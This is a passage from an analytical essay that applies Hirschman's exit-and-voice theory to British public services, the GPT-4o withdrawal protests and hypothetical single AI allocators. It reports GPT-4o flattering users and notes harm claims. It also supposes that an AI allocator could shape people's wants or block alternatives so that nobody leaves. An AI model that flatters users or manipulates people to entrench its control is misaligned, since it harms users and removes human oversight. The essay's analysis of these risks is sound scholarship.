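The strongest result was that people who planned to move were less likely to have voted in local elections. Of those who said they were very likely to move, 63 percent had voted, compared with 81 percent of those who said they were very unlikely to move. Young people move more and vote less, which explains part of the gap, but a smaller difference remained after Dowding and John adjusted for age, income and education. They suggest that people who are about to leave see no point in investing in the area.

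That is plausible, but the survey asked people about a past vote and a future move at the same time. People may not have been planning to move when they voted or abstained two years earlier. Those who feel little attachment to a place may also both skip elections and think about leaving, without either causing the other. People who planned to move to another council's area were no less likely to have voted than those who planned to move within the same area, although only the first group would be leaving the council that provided their services.

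To find people who wanted to leave but couldn't, Dowding and John asked parents whether they would choose a private school, at an assumed £10,000 a year, if their income rose by £20,000. They counted those who said yes as locked in to state schools. Hirschman would expect these parents to use voice the most, and there is some evidence of this. About 14 percent of them had taken part in at least two of four kinds of collective action, compared with 11 percent of other parents. They also complained slightly more about public services in general, but not about schools. The link between being locked in and complaining disappeared after adjustment for other differences.

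Dowding and John's conclusion about schools is firmer than their figures allow. For health care, the pattern was the reverse of that for schools. People who would buy private insurance if they earned £1,000 more complained more after adjustment, but were no more likely to vote or protest. Their later article, *Voice and choice in health care in England*, used all five years of the survey and found that people who couldn't choose private care were likely to complain individually. This supports Hirschman's idea that removing the option to exit produces more complaints, at least in health care, but gives less support to Schoppa's idea that it produces more collective action.

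Ties to other people mattered much more than any kind of exit. Belonging to groups such as sports clubs, churches and unions was by far the best predictor of collective action. Adding membership, trust and knowing one's neighbors to the analysis raised the share of variation it explained from 3 to 18 percent. Some of this link is nearly automatic, since people who join groups are asked to sign petitions. But the link also fits Leipzig and Gdańsk, where churches and workplaces gave people somewhere to organize. More trusting people, however, complained less.

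### Whether the loudest leave first

Dowding and John found only weak evidence for Hirschman's claim that the most vocal people leave first.

About 6 percent of people planning to move to another council's area had taken part in at least three of the four kinds of collective action, compared with 3 percent of those planning to move within the same area. The first group also complained slightly more. Hirschman would expect this, but it may only mean that educated people are more active and also move farther for work.

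People who used private schools or health care did not complain more than others once Dowding and John allowed for other differences. But people who have gone private use fewer public services, so they have less to complain about, and they may have complained the most before they left. Testing this would require comparing how much the same people complained before and after leaving, which the first round of the survey could not do.

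Dowding and John concluded that the effects were too small to justify opposing choice, but that governments should watch for any gradual harm to people left behind. Simmons notes that some of the book's conclusions rest on small differences. The Nigerian railway lost its most demanding customers to trucks, but there is no sign of such a dramatic loss among British patients and parents. One reason may be that most people who would like to use private schools cannot afford them.

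### An experiment with doctors' practices

Surveys like this can't easily separate the effect of having a choice from other differences between people who have one and people who don't. James and John (2021), in *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model*, avoided this problem by assigning choice at random. In July 2018 they asked 1,528 British adults to imagine that their local doctors' (GP) practice had fallen sharply from an outstanding standard and that an independent inspector had confirmed the decline. One group was told that there was no other practice within five miles. A second group had one alternative and a third had four. Everyone rated how likely they would be to complain, alone or with other patients.

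Hirschman's account supports two predictions. If exit replaces voice, people with no alternative should complain most. If people complain only when a provider has something to lose, those with one alternative should complain more than those with none, and perhaps more than those with four.

James and John found that the number of alternatives made no significant difference to either kind of complaint, or to how effective people thought complaining would be. The groups were large enough to detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, so any effect was probably small. How long people had been with their own doctor, one of the measures of loyalty, did not matter either.

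This result counts against both Hirschman's trade-off and Schoppa's claim that a little choice makes people less likely to speak up. However, it only shows what people say they would do about an imaginary doctor. Schoppa's argument is about people who see their neighbors protesting and decide to join them, and an online questionnaire can't reproduce that. People may also have answered from habit, because many have little choice. About a tenth of the population has fewer than two practices within three kilometers, and some practices are full.

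The second half of the experiment had a much clearer result. James and John told half of the participants that the practice had admitted the decline and was working to fix it, and told the rest that it had not responded. Being told of a response raised satisfaction by 3.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Among those with an alternative, it lowered the stated intention to leave by 1.1 points. People who rarely switched providers in other parts of their lives reacted more strongly. In their surveys, Dowding and John also found that people who got no response were less satisfied and more likely to leave.

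James and John sensibly recommend that managers respond to complaints. But the practice in their experiment only admitted the problem and promised to improve, and that was enough to make people much happier. A provider can apparently reduce complaints and departures for a while just by writing a good letter. Real patients would eventually notice if nothing changed, but only those with another practice nearby could then leave.

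### How much pressure switching creates

GP practices receive part of their income as a payment for each patient, so they have a reason to keep patients. In one survey that James and John cite, 52 percent of people said they would consider registering with a different practice near home. But among patients who had changed practice, only 13.9 percent said they left because they were dissatisfied. Most of the rest presumably moved house or had other practical reasons. A practice therefore can't tell whether it is doing badly just from the number of patients it loses, which is a reason to want complaints as well.

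Having more providers to choose from doesn't necessarily make people more likely to switch. James and John describe an experiment by Sebastian Jilke and colleagues in which people with eighteen alternative providers were less likely to leave a declining service than people with three, perhaps because comparing eighteen was too much trouble.

Neither the surveys nor the GP experiment measured whether services got better. A school might teach better to avoid losing pupils, even if no parent complains or leaves, and only exam results could show that. Such an improvement would support Warren's argument that choice can help people who say nothing, but it would not show whether parents had gained any influence over how much the government spends on schools.

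### Leaving a provider and leaving its funder

Suppose a government pays two practices £100 a year per patient, and each has 500 patients. Then 200 of practice A's patients become unhappy.

| What the 200 patients do | Practice A receives | Practice B receives | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | £50,000 | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| Move to practice B | £30,000 | £70,000 | £100,000 |
| Go private but keep paying taxes | £30,000 | £50,000 | £80,000 |

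When patients move to practice B, practice A loses two-fifths of its income. In the terms of Clark and colleagues' game, the practice depends on its patients, so a threat to leave can work. The government pays the same total whichever practice they choose, so threatening to switch does not put pressure on it. If it cuts the payment per patient to £80, both practices lose a fifth of their income and no patient can avoid the effects by switching.

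Patients who go private save the government money, because they still pay taxes for a service they have stopped using. The government is then like Hirschman's lazy monopoly, which is glad to see its most demanding customers leave. But it cannot welcome their exit too openly, because they still vote. In Dowding and John's survey, people who used private services were as likely to vote as anyone else, though they may care less about spending on services they no longer need.

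Choice among publicly funded providers gives people a real exit from a provider, which helps with problems the provider causes but not with those the funder causes. A patient whose doctor is careless, or who is afraid to complain about a doctor she depends on, is much safer if she can register elsewhere. But the funder still sets the budget, decides which treatments to cover and who may open a new practice or school, and sets the rules that all providers must follow. Dowding and John note that central government imposes strict rules and targets even on local councils, so moving to another council's area changes less than one might expect. Rival AI systems that drew on one budget under one set of rules would offer the same limited exit.

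A common funder has one advantage for voice. Shippers who switched to trucks stopped caring about the Nigerian railway, but a patient who moves from one NHS practice to another still depends on the NHS and still has a reason to vote for better funding. Warren's vouchers would preserve this reason, because everyone would want them to be worth more. A government could still cut their value every year as long as voters let it, and parents would have a smaller voucher whichever school they chose.

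People in England can vote against the government that funds their services, and those who can afford it can pay for private services or emigrate. Without those options, choosing between providers would protect them only from bad providers, not from bad government decisions. Dowding and John mention a man who reportedly moved from Durham, in northern England, to Scotland to get cancer drugs. Another English hospital might have treated him more kindly, but the NHS in England decided which drugs its hospitals could normally offer, and Scotland's health service decided separately.

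## The protest against the withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users demanded it back instead of leaving. OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers, then removed it again in February 2026 despite further protests. Unlike patients who change doctors within the NHS, who still depend on the same government, these users could have moved to a company with its own money and models.

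### Withdrawal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became the default model for most ChatGPT users. On August 7, 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that ChatGPT users got no transition period. Programmers kept access through OpenAI's API, the paid interface for building software on its models.

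The next day, complaints filled a Reddit question session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He replied that the company would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan and "watch usage to determine how long to support it". On August 12 he announced that all paying users had it again and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users did not get it back.

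Campaigners continued to protest under the hashtag #Keep4o. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a livestream in late October in which questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Altman promised to keep the model available to paying adults, at least for now. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in fifteen days. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, one of which called for Altman to retire instead of the model, but OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13.

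### What the campaigners wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studies the first days of the campaign. Lai collected the public English-language posts on X that used the hashtag between August 6 and 14, 2025, a total of 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read them all, agreed on ten categories and marked which ones applied to each post. A post counted toward a category only if both had marked it as fitting, and it could count toward several.

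| What the post expressed | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the model as more than a tool | 489 | 33.0% |
| Treating it as a companion | 334 | 22.5% |
| A one-sided emotional bond with it | 325 | 21.9% |
| Feeling valued or understood by it | 143 | 9.6% |
| Relief from loneliness | 110 | 7.4% |
| Getting more work done | 55 | 3.7% |
| Preferring it to human company | 27 | 1.8% |
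| Sharing private matters with it | 19 | 1.3% |
| A better social life | 2 | 0.1% |
| Relying on it for decisions | 1 | 0.1% |

About 59 percent of the posts fitted none of these categories. Lai sorted the rest into two main themes, with 402 posts expressing attachment to the model and 192 expressing dependence on it as a tool. Although one user called the loss of GPT-4o "a huge blow to business", only 55 posts were about productivity, so most of the 192 must have been about feeling respected and understood.

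Lai then tested whether losing a choice turned private grief into a collective demand. Lai used one list of phrases, such as "without warning" or "forced", to identify complaints about lost choice, and another to identify the language of rights. Rights language appeared in 27.7 percent of the posts that complained about lost choice and in 14.9 percent of the others. It appeared in 51.6 percent of the 31 posts with the harshest wording. Complaints about lost choice had no significant link with the language of friendship and grief.

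This is weak support for Lai's explanation. The word search missed about nine in ten of the posts that human readers thought were about lost choice. A single phrase could also have counted on both lists, since the first includes "removed without consent" and the second includes "consent". Ten accounts wrote 28 percent of the posts, and Lai warns that people may exaggerate their feelings for a public audience.

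### Attachment as an exit cost

Few of the posts were about moving to another service, and Lai uses Hirschman to explain why. Many people had built ChatGPT into their work or study, which made leaving inconvenient. They also thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. One user, who called the chatbot Rui, wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." No other company could supply Rui, so the only option left was to put pressure on OpenAI. Lai contrasts this with Jaime Banks's study of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, in which some users recreated their companions on another service.

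Lai's explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the posts, not something the researchers counted. The sample also makes it hard to check, because people who had quietly switched to another chatbot had little reason to post under #Keep4o. Similarly, North Koreans who had become comfortable through trading were less likely to appear in surveys of refugees.

Google and Anthropic offered rivals to OpenAI's chatbot, and people could organize on Reddit and X, which OpenAI did not control. *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess*, a press report from the time, mentions users who said they had cancelled their subscriptions and others who were trying competitors. The rest stayed mainly out of attachment, which could form within weeks. *The day ChatGPT went cold* (2025), in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, describes Markus Schmidt, a composer in Paris who first used ChatGPT in July 2025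 to identify flowers and was soon talking to it about traumas from his youth.

Users were more attached to the model than to the company. While OpenAI supplied GPT-4o, leaving meant losing it, so this attachment worked like Gehlbach's tax on exit. After OpenAI withdrew it, subscribers who left gave up only the hope of getting it back, so threats to cancel became more believable.

### What moved OpenAI in August

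A measured loss of revenue was probably not why OpenAI reversed course. Altman announced the change about a day after GPT-5 came out, when few monthly subscriptions could have come up for renewal. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) links the reversal to cancellations, but OpenAI has not said how many people cancelled.

Altman said at a dinner with reporters the following week that API revenue had roughly doubled in 48 hours, according to the newsletter Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. In The Verge's account, quoted in OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*, he said that API traffic had doubled and that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day. ChatGPT could still have lost subscribers under either account, since the API is a separate business and most ChatGPT users pay nothing.

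OpenAI may still have feared more cancellations, which would explain why it restored GPT-4o only for subscribers. But it was also short of computing power. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes Altman as saying that the company had better models but lacked the capacity to offer them. With 700 million people using ChatGPT each week, running an extra model for everyone would have been expensive.

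Bad publicity fits the timing better. Platformer called the reaction the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history, and much of it was aimed at Altman personally. Of the 598 replies in Lai's sample, 231 were to his account and 60 to OpenAI's. The Verge reported that Altman himself decided to restore the model. The concession was also easy to make, because OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for its API customers.

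OpenAI's explanation is that, like Hirschman's managers, it had not known there was a problem. Altman said the company had assumed that nearly everyone would be happy with an upgrade. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said he was surprised by the "level of attachment", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025). But OpenAI can't have been entirely unaware of this attachment. In a post from the week before the launch, quoted by Willison, it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of emotional dependency.

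A company can know how often people use a model without knowing how much they would mind losing it, and the protest quickly showed OpenAI this. It also embarrassed the company and threatened its subscriptions, so we can't say which of these mattered most in the decision to reverse the withdrawal. The explanations on record come from executives who had reason to present the reversal as listening to customers.

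### Why the retirement went ahead

OpenAI (2026) said in January that newer models had improved in personality and creative work, as GPT-4o's users had asked, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company said that retiring it would let them concentrate on the models most people used. On March 11, OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, one of the replacements it had credited with these improvements (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

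Estimates of how many people 0.1 percent represents vary. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put it at about 100,000, based on 100 million daily users. *OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup*, from the industry newsletter Sources, put it at 800,000, based on 800 million weekly users.

The percentage also understates demand. The total seems to include free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. If 5 percent of users were paying, then 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. OpenAI had also made GPT-4o harder to reach before citing its low use, since subscribers had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat.

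Even so, these users had little financial leverage. If 800,000 of them each paid $20 a month, they would bring in $16 million a month, while OpenAI was by then taking in more than $1 billion.

Keeping the model had become riskier. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they had found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer models. Shortly before the retirement, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. OpenAI's January announcement did not give either the safety concerns or the lawsuits as a reason. The plaintiffs' lawyers think their lawsuits forced the retirement, though they have an interest in saying so.

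It is hard to know how much worse GPT-4o was than other models. The Human Line Project, a support group, said that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it had collected involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default for more than a year, so we'd expect it to account for many of the cases anyway. The evidence that it tended to flatter people is firmer. OpenAI had trained updates to it on which of two answers users preferred, and in April 2025 the company had to undo an update that made the flattery absurd.

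The campaigners pressed OpenAI with petitions and a hashtag, but bereaved families were also suing the company, and a court could award them damages. In August 2025 OpenAI could placate its users at little expense, but by February 2026 doing so again might have led to more lawsuits. We don't know whether it would have kept GPT-4o despite the lawsuits if millions of subscribers had still been using it.

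By then, OpenAI knew what the campaigners wanted but disagreed with them about whether they should have it. Some campaigners thought GPT-4o had saved their lives, including a marketer in Arizona who credited it with talking him out of suicide. Altman had said in October that the model was harming some users in ways they didn't want. Even a well-meaning provider can refuse a request because of such a disagreement, and more protest won't necessarily change its mind. But a ChatGPT user who thought OpenAI was wrong could at least look for something similar elsewhere.

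### Taking a companion elsewhere

Some people left ChatGPT in February. Brandie, a teacher in Texas, reportedly moved the memories of her companion Daniel to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, cancelled her $20 subscription and paid $130 for Anthropic's most expensive plan. Others used the API to set up their own versions of GPT-4o. Exit was evidently possible for some of the people most attached to the model, at least once they had given up hope of keeping it in ChatGPT.

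How hard it is to switch depends on what a person wants to keep:

| What people want to keep | How they can move it | What they may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Past conversations | Download them from ChatGPT | Another chatbot may not pick up where they left off |
| Facts the chatbot has stored about them | Copy them into another chatbot's memory | A different model may use the same facts differently |
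| Ways of working | Reuse their instructions with another model | They have to learn how the new model responds |
| GPT-4o's manner | Use the API, or train another model on GPT-4o's answers | API access is ending, and a copy is only approximate |

The API is a temporary way out, and OpenAI controls it. The company scheduled the oldest version of GPT-4o to end on October 23, 2026, and the rest to end on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

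Portability rules help mostly with what is already easy to move. European data protection law lets people obtain the personal data they have given a company in machine-readable form and pass it to a competitor. That should cover what a user typed, but regulators have interpreted the right as excluding what a company infers about someone, which could leave out part of a chatbot's memory. The law does not entitle users to the model itself.

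An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would solve that problem, because its developer can't take back the copies. OpenAI released two such models two days before GPT-5, but it has never released GPT-4o's parameters. iFeng's *Eight Months After Its Removal, the Campaign to Save GPT-4o Is Still Going* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes an October 7 proposal by a campaigner called BlueBeba. The proposal asked OpenAI to release only the finished model, without the training data or methods. BlueBeba complained that OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o as obsolete while treating it as too valuable to release.

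OpenAI could reasonably object that it would no longer be able to repair or withdraw a model it considers harmful to some people. Most users would also need someone else to run the model, since large models require expensive computers. But several companies could run the same model, so a user who disliked one could move to another without losing the companion. A rival system for allocating food and housing would be much harder to set up, because copying the software would not supply any food or houses.

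## Three ways to preserve exit from a single AI allocator

GPT-4o's users could take their companions elsewhere because other companies had their own computers. People supplied by a single AI system could leave it only if someone had kept an alternative going beforehand. That alternative might be another place to live, an economy outside the system, or a second system able to supply the same people.

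The earlier cases suggest four questions to ask about each of these: who controls the way out, who admits the people who leave, what they live on afterwards, and what the provider loses when they go. For Swedish emigrants in the 1860s, all four answers favored leaving. The ports were open, the United States let them settle, they found work there, and landowners at home lost labor they needed. For East Germans after 1961, only the first answer was unfavorable, but the Wall kept most of them in for 28 years.

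### Communities that people can leave

The purest version of exit is a thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. He asks the reader to imagine a world to live in, including the other people in it. Each of those people can do the same, and anyone who would prefer a world of their own leaves for it. A world lasts only if none of its inhabitants can imagine a better one that would also last. *Robert Nozick's Framework For Utopia* (2009), a post on Let Thousand Nations Bloom, a blog about competing governments, points out that leaving a world and founding a new one both cost nothing in this thought experiment.

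Nozick then argues that each person would receive what others gain from having them, which economists call their marginal contribution. Suppose your presence is worth 10 to the members of any of several communities. If one offers 6, another gains by offering 7, and the bidding continues until you get about 10, the most any of them would give up to have you. The communities can't agree to hold the offer down, because you could always imagine one more that hadn't joined the agreement.

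If machines do all the work, most people contribute nothing to production, and free movement alone would bring them nothing. They would have to rely on two exceptions that Nozick allows. A community may give a newcomer something that takes nothing from the others, such as a place in its social life. And a community whose members all believe in equal shares can divide things equally, although anyone who stops believing in equal shares will leave.

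Nozick also saw that the creator of a world could cheat by imagining inhabitants whose greatest wish is to live there as slaves. They would never leave, so competition would never improve their treatment. He forbids creators to design people's wants in this way. Nobody could enforce such a rule on an AI allocator that also chose what people read and what their children learned. The allocator could shape their wants so that nobody left, even though everyone was free to.

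For the real world, Nozick proposes a "framework" of many communities that people can enter if admitted and leave if they wish, under a minimal state that protects them from force. He lists several ways this falls short of his thought experiment. There may not be enough like-minded people to form the community you want, moving is expensive, communities quarrel, and some will keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He also wonders whether meeting most of his conditions could be worse than meeting fewer.

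Nozick also has an argument for the framework that doesn't depend on bargaining power. He thinks nobody can work out the best society in advance, so people must try many and abandon the bad ones. He insists that ideas be tried in practice and "not merely simulated on a computer". People who expect a single AI planner to do well would dispute this. A good simulation might settle many questions about crops or transport, but it seems less likely to settle whether people will be glad, thirty years on, that they accepted a particular way of life. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shares some of Nozick's caution. It recommends that a society with AI far more capable than people stay able to steer itself, without aiming at a fixed final state.

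Two later writers developed similar schemes. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas compares a free society to a group of islands, each with its own rules. Members who won't follow the rules leave or are excluded, as Norton's review *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021) explains. Kukathas wants no supreme authority over the islands, and he rejects Nozick's claim that the framework amounts to a minimal state, according to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander instead gives his islands a strong central government, UniGov, whose most important task is to guarantee everyone's right to move.

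| | Nozick | Kukathas | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the way out? | A minimal state protects the right to leave | No single authority, but communities may not hold people by force | UniGov, which gives anyone a free ticket and destroys communities that hold people back |
| Who admits people who leave? | Any community that wants them | Any community that wants them | Any community that wants them, and the capital takes everyone |
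| What do they live on? | What a community will give for their contribution | Whatever they can find | The new community's economy, or unsettled land and a free ship |
| What does the old community lose? | Their contribution | A member | A worker |

Alexander's scheme has the best answers to the first two questions. A daughter who no longer wants to live among conservative Christians can go to a UniGov embassy, and UniGov flies her out the next day. All children take a class in which a UniGov representative tells them what other communities exist and how to ask to leave.

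UniGov is also the body that nobody can leave. It commands the only army, moves the refugees and teaches every child. Alexander makes it harmless by having it do little else and by imagining that the islanders are proud of it. If an AI system filled this role and also supplied the islands with food and power, moving between islands would be like switching between English doctors who all depend on one government. People could move away from a cruel mayor, but moving would not help them if the AI cut everybody's rations.

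Alexander also expects the right to leave to restrain oppressors. Factory owners who lost workers to a better factory down the road would have to let the rest unionize. The threat of leaving would mean little in an automated economy, where no island needed workers.

### A right to leave without anywhere to go

Even in an economy that needs workers, a legal right to leave helps only people who can use it. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made this objection in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), writing about women in patriarchal religious and cultural groups. Girls who get little schooling, marry early and grow up believing that a woman's place is at home may have no realistic way out. They often have the most reason to leave but are least able to, and leaders who know this can ignore them.

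Kukathas would disagree that such women are unfree. *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) describes his example of Fatima, a village wife and mother who has never rejected her life. Kukathas counts her as free because nobody would stop her from leaving, even if she does not know that she could. Baccarini and Perhat reply with the example of Meliha, who hates her life but has never heard of any other way to live. If she learned of one, she would probably not survive the journey, and if she survived, she would arrive without the skills to make a living.

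Kukathas can answer that every choice means giving something up. An employer who raises your wage gives you more to lose by quitting, and has done nothing wrong. Baccarini and Perhat accept this but reject the comparison with Meliha, whose community has deliberately made all her alternatives miserable. Their distinction matters for an AI allocator, which could make leaving unattractive in either way. If it supplied people so well that life elsewhere looked poor, they would have little to complain about. If it blocked their schooling, or bought up the land where they could have farmed, it would be doing what Meliha's community did. An outsider who saw only that nobody was leaving couldn't tell which it had done.

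Leaving also requires somebody to let you in. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to leave any country but no general right to enter another, though people facing persecution may seek asylum. Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) similarly gives strangers a right to visit a country but not to settle in it. The archipelago schemes have the same problem, because the freedom to form a community with people you choose includes the freedom to keep others out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* discusses a right to exclude alongside the right to exit. Kukathas later acknowledged, in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), that a right of exit depends partly on the society a person hopes to enter.

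Automation would probably widen this gap. The United States let Swedes settle when it wanted farmers and laborers. A country whose machines do the work has less reason to accept immigrants, because they would be more people to support. Only a place that admits everyone, like Alexander's capital, closes the gap completely, and it would need enough resources to feed everyone who came.

Alexander doubts that people would use the right to exit much. He points out that Americans can move to any of fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but few move for political reasons. Friends, family and jobs keep most people where they are, and he thinks only the very poor and the very rich leave easily. This is good evidence that exit would not sort people into their ideal communities, but weaker evidence that it gives them no protection. A government that expects people to leave if it behaves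 badly enough may behave better, and then nobody has to leave. Only a small minority of Swedes left in any one year, even after the failed harvests.

### A world with no neighbors

All these schemes need more than one place with its own resources. Even a well-intentioned world government would remove that condition, and political thinkers have long worried about this. Kant preferred separate states to a universal monarchy because he expected laws to lose their force as a government's territory grew, until a "soulless despotism" collapsed into anarchy. His argument was mostly about how such a government would rule, while Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had escaped from Nazi Germany, was more concerned with whether people could flee it. In a 1970 interview, she said that nobody would be able to escape a world government's police until the government fell apart.

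The American law professor Ilya Somin develops the point in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*. Somin both favors nearly open borders and opposes a world state because people can improve their lives by moving. A single voter almost never changes the result of an election, so few voters bother to learn much about policy. Someone deciding where to live changes her own situation, so she has good reason to learn about the options first. Under an oppressive world government, she would have nowhere to go. Somin concedes that a world government might make it easier to move between regions, but notes that many governments restrict movement within their own borders.

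Somin also understates his case through an arithmetic mistake. He supposes that a democratic world government has a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, and puts the risk over a century at 37 percent. That is the chance that it stays democratic, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so the risk of dictatorship is about 63 percent. The 1 percent is only an illustration, but even a small yearly risk becomes large if it never stops and nobody outside can reverse the result.

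"The Totalitarian Threat," a 2008 chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan, explains why a tyranny without free neighbors might last longer. Caplan's extracts in Econlib's *What the Future Holds* begin with the fact that the worst regimes were fairly brief. Hitler's ended in military defeat, while the Soviet Union and China became less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. To last, a totalitarian state needs successors who believe in it. If it has freer rivals, it must let able people learn from them or fall behind, and what those people learn abroad undermines their faith. Without rivals, it could keep the next generation of leaders ignorant. In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan quotes the chapter's estimate of a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.

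The number is a guess, as Caplan admits, and the historical argument rests on a handful of regimes. East Germany fits the argument well, since West German television reached most homes, but North Korea fits badly, because the Kim family has twice passed power from father to son with a rich democracy next door. Free neighbors may make a tyranny more likely to end soon, but they evidently don't guarantee it.

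Caplan identifies a political danger, movement toward world government, and a technological one, anything that solves the problem of succession. An AI system that ran the only economy would combine them, because it wouldn't age or need an heir, and there would be no foreign example to unsettle any officials it had.

### Living outside the system

People who can't move to another country might still stop relying on the allocator, as North Koreans did when they bought food from one another. But those markets depended on supplies the government controlled, so a safer parallel economy would have to produce its own necessities.

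A hectare of wheat at the world's average yield, about 3.5 tonnes, can feed about 15 people for a year at 2,100 calories a day. The world has around 1.4 billion hectares of arable land, so feeding everyone on wheat alone would take less than half of it, before allowing for seed and waste. But that yield depends on fertilizer. A field left unfertilized for many years may produce only about 1 tonne per hectare, enough for about four people, and at that yield the world's arable land could not feed the present population. Making nitrogen fertilizer takes a chemical plant and either natural gas or a great deal of electricity. Whoever owns these can halve a harvest by withholding fertilizer.

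Tractors, pumps, solar panels and spare parts last longer than fertilizer, so a community could store them for many years, though it would eventually need a factory to replace them. Computing is the hardest to replace. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, but the chips that run it wear out, and only a few factories make advanced ones, using lithography machines that a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies. A parallel economy might run for a decade on stored chips and then have to do without. People could survive without computers, as they did for thousands of years, but they would work far harder for poorer goods.

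The allocator might be able to shut such an economy down without seizing anything. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making even necessities unaffordable in a rich economy. If a farm earns its owner 1,000 a year from wheat and a data center would pay 50,000 in rent for the site, most owners will eventually accept, and tenants will have no say. A community could protect itself by forbidding anyone to sell land. But members who left would then lose their share of the land, as they did in the classic kibbutz, so the rule that preserved the community's exit from the allocator would make it harder for individuals to leave the community.

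Suppose the allocator supplies each person with goods worth 100 and life outside is worth 20. Someone who wants her allotment raised to 105 can't credibly threaten to leave, because she would lose 80. But if the allocator cuts her to 10 as a punishment, she would be better off leaving. Inferior goods outside therefore set a floor under how badly the allocator can treat people, but give people no influence over anything above it. The floor matters a great deal to critics, because the power to starve someone is the most frightening one a single provider has.

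The allocator would lose little if people left for a parallel economy, unless it had a use for the land they lived on there. Such an economy is therefore better at protecting people than at changing the allocator's conduct.

A parallel economy would also be hard to sustain. While the allocator fed everyone well, few people would want to work on a farm to preserve an option they hoped never to use, and within a generation nobody might remember how. Governments solve a similar problem when they keep grain reserves and train soldiers in peacetime. Society would probably have to pay people to live in the parallel economy, using resources the allocator did not control.

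### Rival allocators

A second system with its own farms, power stations and computers could offer people goods of the same quality as the first. The hard part is keeping the two systems separate while letting people move between them.

In the 1990s, the economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger proposed something close to this for Europe, which they called "functional, overlapping, competing jurisdictions" (FOCJ). Each would perform a single function, such as running schools, over whatever area suited that function. Several could operate in the same place, so people could switch without moving house, either individually or by a vote of their town. Members would elect a jurisdiction's leaders and pay taxes directly to it. Swiss school communes and American special districts, which run services such as water or fire protection, already work a little like this. Frey and Eichenberger wanted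 people to be able to leave freely but allowed a jurisdiction to charge newcomers for joining. They also wanted the European Union to protect the right to set up new ones.

Each of these jurisdictions would have its own revenue and would lose some of it whenever a member left. Splitting up functions would also make it safer to complain. If one AI system grew food and another managed housing, a tenant could complain about a leaking roof without risking her meals.

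The design assumes that people pay taxes, but in a fully automated economy most would have no wages to tax, so an allocator would lose nothing when they left. For it to lose something, each person would need a claim on resources, such as a share of the land, energy and computing power, that they could take with them.

Suppose allocators A and B each supply 1,000 people, and each person's claim is worth 10 units of output a year. B delivers 7 units to each person and keeps 3. A cuts its deliveries to 5 units each, so 300 of its people move to B.

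| | A keeps | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone moves | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| After 300 people move with their claims | 3,500 | 3,900 |
| After 300 people move without them | 6,500 | 900 |

If claims move with people who leave, A loses 1,500 and B gains 900, so A has a reason to treat people better and B has a reason to admit them. If the resources stay with the allocators, A gains from driving people out and B gains from refusing them. Movable claims therefore deal well with all the questions except who controls exit, because somebody still has to make A hand over the resources.

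The philosopher Michael Otsuka has proposed an archipelago with a similar aim, in which people have a substantial, not just formal, right to leave their community. Baccarini and Perhat think it more promising than Kukathas's version but too unstable to last, and they prefer an ordinary constitutional state.

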